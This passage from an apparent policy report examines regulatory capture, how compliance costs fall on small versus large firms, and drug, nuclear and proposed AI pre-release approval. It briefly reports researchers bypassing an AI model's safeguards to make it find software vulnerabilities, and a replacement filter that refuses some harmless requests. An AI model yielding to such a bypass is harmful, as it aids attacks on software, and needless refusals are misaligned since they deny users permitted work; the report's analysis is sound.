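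Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, at least among the mostly American agencies that their contributors studied. The effect of capture is very hard to measure, however, because that requires estimating what the rule would have looked like without the industry's involvement. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws Congress has passed as one measure of the public interest, so that capture means a departure from what Congress intended. This test can identify an agency that neglects its duties, but not an industry's influence on the statute itself. It also offers little help with frontier AI in the United States, where Congress has passed no safety statute to serve as a benchmark.

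Strong capture doesn't always call for deregulation, because the capture may have weakened the rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". Abolishing the airline board's controls helped passengers because the controls themselves were the problem. But if a safety agency had stopped inspections at the industry's request, abolishing the agency would give the industry the rest of what it wanted. The public would need a replacement that did the inspections.

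## Compliance costs and company size

A rule can put small companies at a disadvantage even if it applies equally to every company. Each company has to read the law, write a safety framework and set up a way to report incidents, and this takes about as long at a company with a thousand customers as at one with a billion. Economists call a cost that doesn't grow with sales a fixed cost, and it takes up a smaller share of a large company's revenue.

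In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company could profit from differences like this. A company that cuts prices to drive out competitors has to lose money first, and may never earn it back. If it can raise its competitors' costs instead, it benefits as soon as they charge more or sell less, even if none of them goes bankrupt. It may be willing to pay more itself to do this. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $4 to its rivals', and the market price rises by $3. The large company earns $2 more per unit, while its rivals earn $1 less.

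In a well-known American case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal mining company accused the miners' union and the largest coal companies of agreeing on high industry-wide wages to force small mines to close. The large mines relied more on machinery, so a wage increase cost them less per ton.

Fixed compliance costs don't change what it costs to serve one more customer, so companies that stay in the market have no immediate reason to raise their prices. An incumbent therefore gains from a fixed compliance cost only if some rivals leave or some entrants never start, and these are the effects to look for in the evidence.

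### A $2 million bill for three companies

Suppose a law costs each AI developer it covers $2 million a year. The table shows the share of its revenue that each of three companies would pay if the law covered every developer, and if it covered only those with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in the American state laws do.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
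|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2 million (20% of revenue) | Nothing |
| $490 million | $2 million (0.41%) | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $2 million (0.02%) | $2 million (0.02%) |

With no threshold, the smallest company pays a thousand times the share of revenue that the largest one pays, and many start-ups wouldn't survive losing a fifth of their revenue. The largest company could easily come out ahead. If the smallest one closed and half of its sales went to the largest, the largest would gain $5 million in sales. At a 40% profit margin, those sales would cover its whole compliance cost.

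The threshold removes this problem but creates a jump in compliance costs. A company with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays $2 million, or 0.4% of its revenue. If a company with $490 million in revenue makes 10 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, growing to $510 million would earn it another $2 million, all of which would go to compliance. It would therefore gain from growing only if it expected to get well past the threshold.

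Both effects look small next to the price of building a frontier model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates that a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, required an investment of about €457 million, mostly for chips and other hardware. A model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, would have required about €2 billion. A compliance cost of $2 million is roughly 0.4% of the GPT-4 figure and 0.1% of the larger one. The estimates assume that the developer buys its hardware, which it could reuse for later models, so they probably overstate the cost of any single model. But even if the larger figure were ten times too high, compliance would add only about 1% to the cost.

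A start-up with $10 million in revenue can train such a model only if investors give it many times that amount, and $2 million in compliance costs seems unlikely to deter them. At the frontier, the cost of computing is a much higher barrier to entry than this kind of compliance. Fixed compliance costs are a more serious concern in laws that cover companies with ordinary budgets.

### Websites after the GDPR

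The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies use personal data. Since 25 May 2018, it has applied to companies of all sizes, including foreign ones that serve people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video hosting and similar services. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors' servers each site contacted. A week after the law took effect, the average site used about 12.5 vendors, down from 14.5.

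The sites mostly dropped small vendors. Concentration rose by 17% on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Google's share of connections between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell slightly. Google also lost customers, though its competitors lost more. The proportion of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%.

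Johnson and colleagues suggest that, when choosing suppliers, the websites preferred large vendors because their products were better or because a big name seemed legally safer. This seems different from the simple explanation that small companies can't afford their own compliance. There was little support for the theory that visitors more readily consent to sharing data with companies they recognise, since concentration rose by a similar amount whether or not a site had installed a consent tool.

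By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration had returned to their levels before the law. In advertising, however, sites still used 6.3% fewer vendors, and the market was 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years and might have used even more by then without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have concluded that they could return to their earlier practices. If so, the privacy benefit faded for the same reason as the harm to competition, and stricter enforcement might have prolonged both. Even the early privacy benefit was mixed, since fewer companies received each visitor's data but the largest ones handled a bigger share of it.

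### A third of the apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported much larger and longer-lasting effects on mobile apps. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. About a third of all available apps left the store in the three quarters around that date, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2% afterward.

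The apps that disappeared had few users, together accounting for an average of 3.3% of total usage. The apps that were never launched probably mattered more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as entry overall. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how readily people swap one app for another to estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%. That figure doesn't include the value of better privacy.

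Users gained some privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50% to about 44%. When apps are weighted by how much people used them, the share fell from 57% to 47%. Part of this decline started before the law.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the claim that the GDPR caused the mass exit. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps built for old versions of Android, and the researchers argued that this removal was its first big one in ten years. The number of apps in Google's store began to fall sharply more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before the law.

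Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected apps to compare with. They tried using apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, but between 37.7% and 50% of those apps disappeared in the following year, compared with 42.1% for EU developers. They take this as a sign that the law had effects worldwide, but one would expect the same result if Google had removed old apps regardless of where they came from.

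The finding about new apps is more convincing, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. The decline also continued into 2020. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. The law probably discouraged many small products, though a before-and-after comparison can't establish how many.

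### Firms that stay at 49 employees

Exempting small firms should prevent much of this, but it can also discourage them from growing. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has to create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labour ministry detailed information on its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost.

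Normally the number of firms declines smoothly as size increases. In France there is a bulge just below 50 employees, a gap just above, and fewer large firms than this pattern would predict. From these distortions, Garicano and colleagues calculated that reaching 50 employees was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on a firm's labour. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if French wages could fall freely. The bulge is clear in the raw data, but the GDP estimates depend heavily on their model.

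Small firms benefited most, because they did not have to comply and the duties lowered wages by reducing demand for workers. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost a little. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a rule that protects incumbents, although the size threshold does keep the most capable small firms from growing into competitors.

An AI company is less likely to hold its revenue at $499 million than a French firm is to stay at 49 employees. The cost in France rises with every worker a firm employs, whereas the duties in the state laws are mostly fixed, so they matter less as a company grows past the threshold. A family business may be content with 49 employees for decades, but investors in an AI start-up expect its revenue to multiply and would hardly give that up to save a few million dollars.

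### Which companies spend most on compliance

Small American firms spend less of their wage bill on compliance than medium-sized ones. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured this by rating 19,636 work tasks on how closely they relate to regulation and combining the ratings with government data on occupations and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on whether the estimate includes work such as preparing taxes.

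The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found that it was lower at small firms because they are exempt from many rules, and at very large firms because they save money by giving the work to specialists. The researchers found no sign that inspectors went easier on either group.

Mid-sized firms have outgrown the exemptions but can't yet afford a compliance department. This counts against the usual claim that regulation burdens the smallest companies most. But the data cover only existing firms, so they leave out anyone who gave up before hiring an employee. They also don't separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems.

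In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that new firms used to enter US industries where investors valued existing companies highly relative to their assets, a sign of good profits. From the late 1990s this connection largely disappeared. They attribute the change to regulation and lobbying, and find that regulation slows the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that lobby heavily. But they measure regulation by counting restrictions in the text of federal rules. This treats a requirement to fill in a form the same as one that doubles the cost of a factory, so the result is weak evidence about any particular law.

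### What AI laws might cost

All the published estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws involve a lot of guesswork. The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules for large models, produced one of the most detailed in December 2023. It based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation, and counted only work that developers weren't already doing.

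| Cost per model | Trained with 10^24 operations | Trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal testing | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal testing figure for the smaller model assumes five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries. The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible, which seems fair for developers of this size. But by its own estimates, the developer of the smaller model would pay about 19 times as large a share of its total investment as the developer of the larger one. The percentages would be higher if the developer rented its computers, because the total investment would be smaller.

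*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that developers can follow a code of practice to comply with the final Act, but the code contains no estimate of the cost. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code's only comment on cost is that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

The same article reports an estimate that is more worrying for small companies. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that complying with the rules on high-risk uses would cost roughly $600,000 per system at the start and another $100,000 a year. The rules will apply to small providers too. A company with $10 million in revenue that sells one hiring tool would spend 6% of revenue on start-up costs and 1% every year after that.

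In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critique of the state's RAISE Act, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as evidence that the law's costs would be unpredictable.

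Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, is small for a company of the size the law covers. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $281,000, or 0.06% of $500 million in revenue. At $395 an hour, a rate Rinehart quotes elsewhere for contract software engineers, it would cost $1.1 million, or about 0.2%. The bill he tested also required regular outside audits, which the amended law doesn't. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and a company's real cost may depend more on how many lawyers check each document than on the law's text.

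None of these estimates is for California's SB 53, but the amended New York law is close enough that the costs should be similar. Large developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so much of the spending isn't new. The Illinois audit will add to the cost. The Future Society's figure of about €410,000 for outside evaluation gives a very rough idea of how much, since it covers testing a model rather than auditing a company.

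Official estimates aren't necessarily more reliable. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) examined a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected 5,000 hours of work a year in total, or 333 per company if the rule covered 15. Industry groups called this far too low. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart also cited a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, who found that one agency had underestimated the cost of a form by as much as $270 million while another had overestimated the time by more than 12 million hours.

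Estimates like these can lose their context when people repeat them. The 1,140 hours was the highest of three chatbots' estimates for a rule that would have covered at most 15 companies, all with very advanced models or computing clusters. The newsletter From the New World imagined dozens of such rules applied to tens of thousands of companies, and used the figure to argue that AI rules block start-ups and benefit incumbents.

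All these estimates also leave out sales lost if a company has to postpone a release. Those lost sales can be the largest cost where a regulator has to approve a product before release, but none of the three state laws requires such approval.

### How the costs could still reach small companies

Based on these figures, current laws on frontier models are unlikely to shut out small developers, because the main duties don't apply to them and the cost is low for companies that must comply. The exemption may not protect small developers completely, though.

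Customers could ask a small developer for safety information that the law doesn't require it to produce. A bank that uses AI to assess loans may want the same test results and safety documents from every supplier, whatever the supplier's revenue. It may also find it easier to buy from a large developer with a published framework. In the GDPR study, websites dropped small vendors when their own legal risk went up, which is some evidence that this could happen. Nobody has yet shown that it is happening with AI, and if the documents help a bank avoid dangerous products, the public would benefit from some of the lost sales.

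Differences between state laws may also add to compliance costs. Differences between frontier model laws mostly affect large developers for now, but laws on the use of AI and personal data reach many more companies. California's privacy law covers about 52,000 businesses, and the state's economists estimated that a new risk assessment would take a business 120 hours and cost $6,768 in the first year.

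Rinehart calculates that the same work would cost $17,760 at the rate for outside consultants. If ten states each required a separate assessment, a company with $10 million in revenue would pay $177,600, or 1.8% of its revenue. If the states accepted one another's documents, it would pay $17,760. Many slightly different laws on everyday uses of AI therefore pose a greater risk to a small company than a strict law on frontier models does.

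The thresholds could also fall. However, the clearest change so far has narrowed coverage, since New York's switch to a revenue test exempted start-ups with large computing budgets and few sales.

A threshold becomes stricter over time if nobody updates it. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about what $372 million is worth today, and computing power keeps getting cheaper, so more companies will be able to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. A legislature could also lower the threshold, for example after an accident involving a small developer. If it lowered the revenue threshold to $50 million and left the duties unchanged, compliance costs of $2 million would equal 4% of the smallest covered company's revenue, ten times the share at the present threshold.

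## Approval before sale: medicines, nuclear reactors and AI models

The American state laws require disclosure but let a developer release a model whenever it likes. Under pre-market approval, the developer must wait for permission from a regulator, who may refuse. The delay costs the company money on top of the paperwork. If a new model would bring in $50 million a month, a six-month review postpones $300 million in sales, 150 times the $2 million compliance bill in the earlier example. A start-up with one product and five months of cash would go bankrupt before the regulator approved its model.

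A regulator who can stop a product can err by approving something harmful or by blocking or delaying something good. A review is worth having if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds what people lose while they wait. Regulators feel more pressure to avoid harmful approvals, because patients injured by a drug can testify to Congress, while patients who died waiting for a better one usually never knew it existed.

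### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

From 1938, an American drug company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, the company could start selling after sixty days unless the agency rejected the application. It didn't have to show that the drug worked, and hardly anyone supervised the tests on people.

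Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, considered its testing inadequate and held up the application. More than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets still went to 1,200 American doctors, who had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. About 20,000 patients took the tablets, and ten babies were born with deformities.

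Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. A drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not object, and a company had to prove in well-controlled trials that its drug was effective as well as safe. It also needed the agency's permission before testing on people. According to Seidman, the company Parke-Davis submitted a 27-page application for a drug in 1938, a 430-page application for another in 1958 and an application of about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968.

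An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The agency approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Whether approving a product is a mistake can depend on who uses it and under what controls. Seidman complained that the system at the time offered almost nothing between a ban and unrestricted prescribing.

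### Did the amendments do more harm than good?

The number of innovative new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to about 17 a year in the late 1960s. Sam Peltzman, whose model of regulated prices is discussed earlier in this report, published an influential study of this decline in 1973. He wanted to know whether the money the amendments saved patients on useless drugs outweighed the benefits they lost when useful drugs were kept off the market.

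Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had led doctors to buy useless drugs, they would gradually find out and demand would fall. He compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. According to Seidman's summary, he estimated annual savings of roughly $100 million. He estimated annual losses of $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. That makes a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

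Peltzman's argument is weakest where it assumes that doctors find out which drugs don't work. Seidman observes that a doctor who doesn't run large controlled experiments learns little from experience and relies heavily on what the manufacturer says. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review drugs that had come onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only safety. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them, about three in ten, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades. Some may have worked but lacked a good trial to show it, but it's still hard to reconcile that share with Peltzman's finding of almost no waste.

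It is also unclear how much of the decline the amendments caused. New drugs were already becoming scarcer before 1962, and the same thing happened in other countries. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, reasoning that British companies faced the same scientific difficulties but lighter rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So regulation probably did deprive Americans of some new drugs, but a before-and-after comparison overstates its effect. Nobody has a good estimate of the disasters that stricter testing prevented.

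### Large and small drug companies

In a 1990 paper, *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas examined which companies bore the losses, again using Britain for comparison. He found that the rules badly damaged the research productivity of smaller American companies. Large companies lost much less, and they gained sales because they faced fewer competing products. This is about the closest the evidence on medicines comes to a simple case of a safety rule entrenching incumbents.

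Research on generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, also suggests that approval keeps competitors out. Mulligan (2022) found that more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after a 2017 law lowered the regulatory barriers for generics. In his model, easier entry for generics somewhat discourages the invention of new drugs, but the gain from competition is larger.

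New companies have still entered the drug industry, however. Since the 1980s, biotechnology start-ups have invented a large share of new drugs. Many then sell or license the drug to a big company that can pay for the final trials, so the start-up survives as a supplier and the incumbent still sells to the customer.

None of this establishes capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the large companies hadn't campaigned for the 1962 amendments in order to ruin small ones. Daniel Carpenter offered an explanation in his 2004 paper *Protection without Capture*. A regulator who wants to avoid approving a bad drug will trust a company with a long record more quickly, and will approve the first treatment for a disease faster than the fifth because patients have more to gain from it. Both tendencies benefit established companies. An honest regulator can therefore produce the same pattern of approvals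 as a captured one, so statistics on who gets approved faster can't show whether a regulator is captured.

### Reputation and deadlines

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, centers on a motive that Stigler's theory leaves out. Carpenter argues that officials want doctors, scientists, journalists and Congress to think them competent and careful, because the agency's independence depends on it. Kelsey became a national hero for refusing to approve thalidomide, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. This concern for reputation protects against one form of capture, because it gives officials a strong reason to resist an industry that wants quick approvals. It also gives them a reason to be slower than patients would choose, since a disaster would damage the agency's reputation far more than a delay.

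By the late 1980s, AIDS activists had made the FDA's delays in approving drugs visible and embarrassing. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required companies to pay a fee with each application. Reviews became much faster as the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and tried to decide most applications by a deadline, which came to be about a year for ordinary drugs and six months for urgent ones.

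There is better evidence of trouble from the FDA's review deadlines than from industry funding of its reviewers' salaries. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew one of these drugs for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high as for similar drugs approved at other times. The estimate is very rough (the statistical range ran from 1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare, and FDA officials disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The most likely reason is that reviewers were hurried, which would lead to the same mistakes whoever paid them.

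### Reactors and the industry that stopped growing

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian reactors and decide whether they were safe enough to build. Critics said nobody could do both honestly. Congress agreed in 1974 and split the commission, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a separate agency.

An approval system can apparently shrink an industry, hurting incumbents, while also keeping entrants out. American utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. They built coal and gas plants instead, and the four American reactor manufacturers lost nearly all their domestic orders even though they already had approved designs. Approval didn't help newcomers either. Decades later, NuScale, a start-up with a small reactor, reported spending more than $500 million to prepare the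 design application that regulators accepted.

People have long disputed how much of this the regulators caused. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, costs fell for the earliest reactors, then rose steeply for those begun from the late 1960s. They were highest for plants that were still unfinished when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979. In South Korea, costs fell. This suggests that reactors don't have to be expensive, and that a country can build them for less by repeating the same design under stable rules. Critics objected that the figures leave out interest, which is a large expense when construction takes ten years, and that nobody had independently checked the Korean numbers.

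In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the increase in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the shell that holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, whereas most products get cheaper as more are built.

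These findings reduce the share of the blame that belongs to safety rules, but by less than they first seem to. When a regulator changes a requirement halfway through construction, workers wait while engineers redesign the pipes, and the accounts record the expense as supervision and low productivity. Timing is a better argument against blaming the 1974 reform, because costs were already climbing for reactors begun in the late 1960s under the earlier agency, which was considered too friendly to the industry. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, because electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates were high.

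The most likely reason that incumbents did better in medicines than in reactors is that patients had fewer alternatives than utilities did. A utility can burn coal instead, but a patient with an infection still needs a medicine. Approval therefore brings companies excess profits only where customers have to keep buying from those already approved.

### Licences for AI models

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought wide attention to the idea of licensing AI in May 2023, when he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would issue and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. He said the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source developers. Congress did not act on the proposal, and two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

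The idea came back in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security flaws in software. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that future models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", Fortune (2026) reported. The White House soon retreated. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary testing of up to 30 days and specified that it could not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, a clause that the presidential adviser David Sacks had pushed for, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

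About a week later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for much more. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were vague, because rules written too early would have demanded the wrong things. Now that the dangers were clearer, he wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computation for four risks:

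- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. He limited that power to the four areas and asked for protection against political favouritism. He preferred aircraft regulation as a template.

Anthropic (2026) published a softer, more detailed version alongside the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which the state laws miss, and the revenue threshold would rise with inflation. Developers would test their own models and hire at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a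 review. An agency could impose fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Optional safeguards include requiring the agency to go to court first and limiting it to acting on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator. Under that limit, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk.

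A power to block a product is weaker than a requirement for permission. Under the 1962 drug law, a drug stays off the market until it is approved. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer that had met its duties could release its model unless the agency objected, which is closer to the drug law of 1938. OpenAI's plan of the same month is weaker than either. It would require a government evaluation before release, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluators couldn't block a release and that the developer could go ahead if they missed a deadline. If the agency had too few staff to finish on time, developers could therefore release models without the evaluation.

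Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. Most start-ups would be far below Anthropic's thresholds, so the difficulty would fall on the few that try to catch up with the leaders. Khan describes the requirements in OpenAI's plan as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it crosses into the frontier group, and the same is true of certification.

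A challenger that budgets $1 billion a year would spend $250 million during a three-month review. Some of that would pay for work on its next model, but the company would have little to sell in the meantime. An incumbent waiting for approval could still sell last year's model. Approval would therefore favour incumbents even if every test were fair and free of charge.

### Approval without written rules

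In June 2026 the US government exercised something like a veto anyway. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier use of export controls of this kind.

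The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download, could find the same flaws. If so, customers lost access for nearly three weeks to prevent something that was already possible. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the government never published its reasons, so readers cannot compare the two accounts. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often, a small but permanent loss for customers.

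Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to customers whose names it had shared with the government. The company called the limit voluntary. It opened the model to the public on 9 July after further testing. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, described the arrangement as an informal licensing regime, and that other critics warned that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could decide which companies reach the market.

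There is no public evidence that officials used these powers to favour one company over another, and both companies they held back were leaders. But a system like this rewards companies with good contacts in Washington, which few start-ups have. The FDA's rules are slow and expensive to follow, but they are at least published. Amodei's proposed limits on discretion would improve on what his company went through that June.

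### Where a model differs from a drug or a reactor

AI has some of the features that justify approval elsewhere. Customers can't judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, just as patients can't judge a drug. For the worst risks, reactors are a closer comparison, because an accident may harm people who never bought anything, and buyers who are careful about their own safety don't protect them.

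The comparison with drugs is weakest on testing. A drug trial compares how many patients recover with and without the drug. Khan notes that there is no accepted method for measuring loss of control or AI that improves itself. Carpenter, an expert on the FDA's history, and Carson Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would fit frontier AI badly, partly for this reason and partly because the product is hard to define. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but lists steps that governments should pursue before they apply it to frontier models.

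A pill contains the same chemical five years after its trial, but an approved AI model can become more capable without any change to the model itself. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, a model's abilities depend on the software that other people connect it to and on how long it is allowed to think about each question. They add that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, before the developer applies to release the model. Someone could steal the model, or its developer could misuse it, while the application was still being written, whereas a reactor can't melt down before it is fueled.

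AI models also go out of date faster than drugs get approved. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. In AI, a small model can match a large one from the previous generation within months. Even a one-year review would often approve a model that nobody wanted any more. An approval system for models therefore has to be fast, but the FDA's experience with deadlines shows how reviews done quickly can go wrong.

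### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that the company or its partners controlled. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps the weights, so a regulator's only chance to block such a model is before its release.

A regulator with no bias against open-weight models would still treat them more strictly than closed ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if it proves harmful. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a month to its users and has a 2% chance of a flaw that does $1 billion of damage a month. A three-month review would certainly find the flaw, but the delay would cost users $300 million. If the model is closed and the developer withdraws it after one month of damage, the expected harm without a review is $20 million, too little to justify the delay. If the model has open weights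 and the damage continues for two years until defences catch up, the expected harm is $480 million, and the review is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and the risk of an irreversible catastrophe would justify reviewing either model.

Developers of open models would also find the test harder to pass. The test in Anthropic's framework is whether a model is dangerous "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed model can pass because of filters and monitoring on the company's servers. An open model with the same abilities would have few safeguards to count, since users can remove or retrain them. So a rule worded the same for everyone could approve the products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and block those of their open competitors.

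That possibility set off an argument in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models at a much lower price. More than 200 companies signed a letter defending open weights, quoted in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argued that outsiders can inspect and fix open models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates "single points of failure". Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

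Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield his company from competition without stopping any terrorists. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and wanted the results used to decide whether openness was too risky. He doubted the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a virus might spread long before anyone could manufacture a vaccine. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, similarly covers open models by defining "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify and copy.

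Amodei's answer addresses the charge that he wants a ban, but not the test's unequal effect. Whether that effect is justified depends on how dangerous the models are. The case for accepting it is strongest for biological weapons and weaker for abilities that are already widely available. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If American regulators blocked an open model for its hacking skills, a foreign developer might publish an equally capable one within months. American users could download it in an afternoon, without passing through the customs checks that allow the FDA to have a shipment of pills seized. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to work. Without global testing, an American approval system would restrict American open-weight developers most, and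 their customers could switch to foreign models, much as utilities could switch to other power sources when reactors became too expensive.

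## Regulators that depend on the industry's knowledge

When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it acted on a finding by Amazon researchers. Regulators often depend on companies in this way to judge frontier models, airliners and oil wells. The companies hold the test data, employ most of the experts and hire many of the officials who leave government. A regulator can therefore come to serve an industry without bribes or threats.

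### Burying an agency in paper

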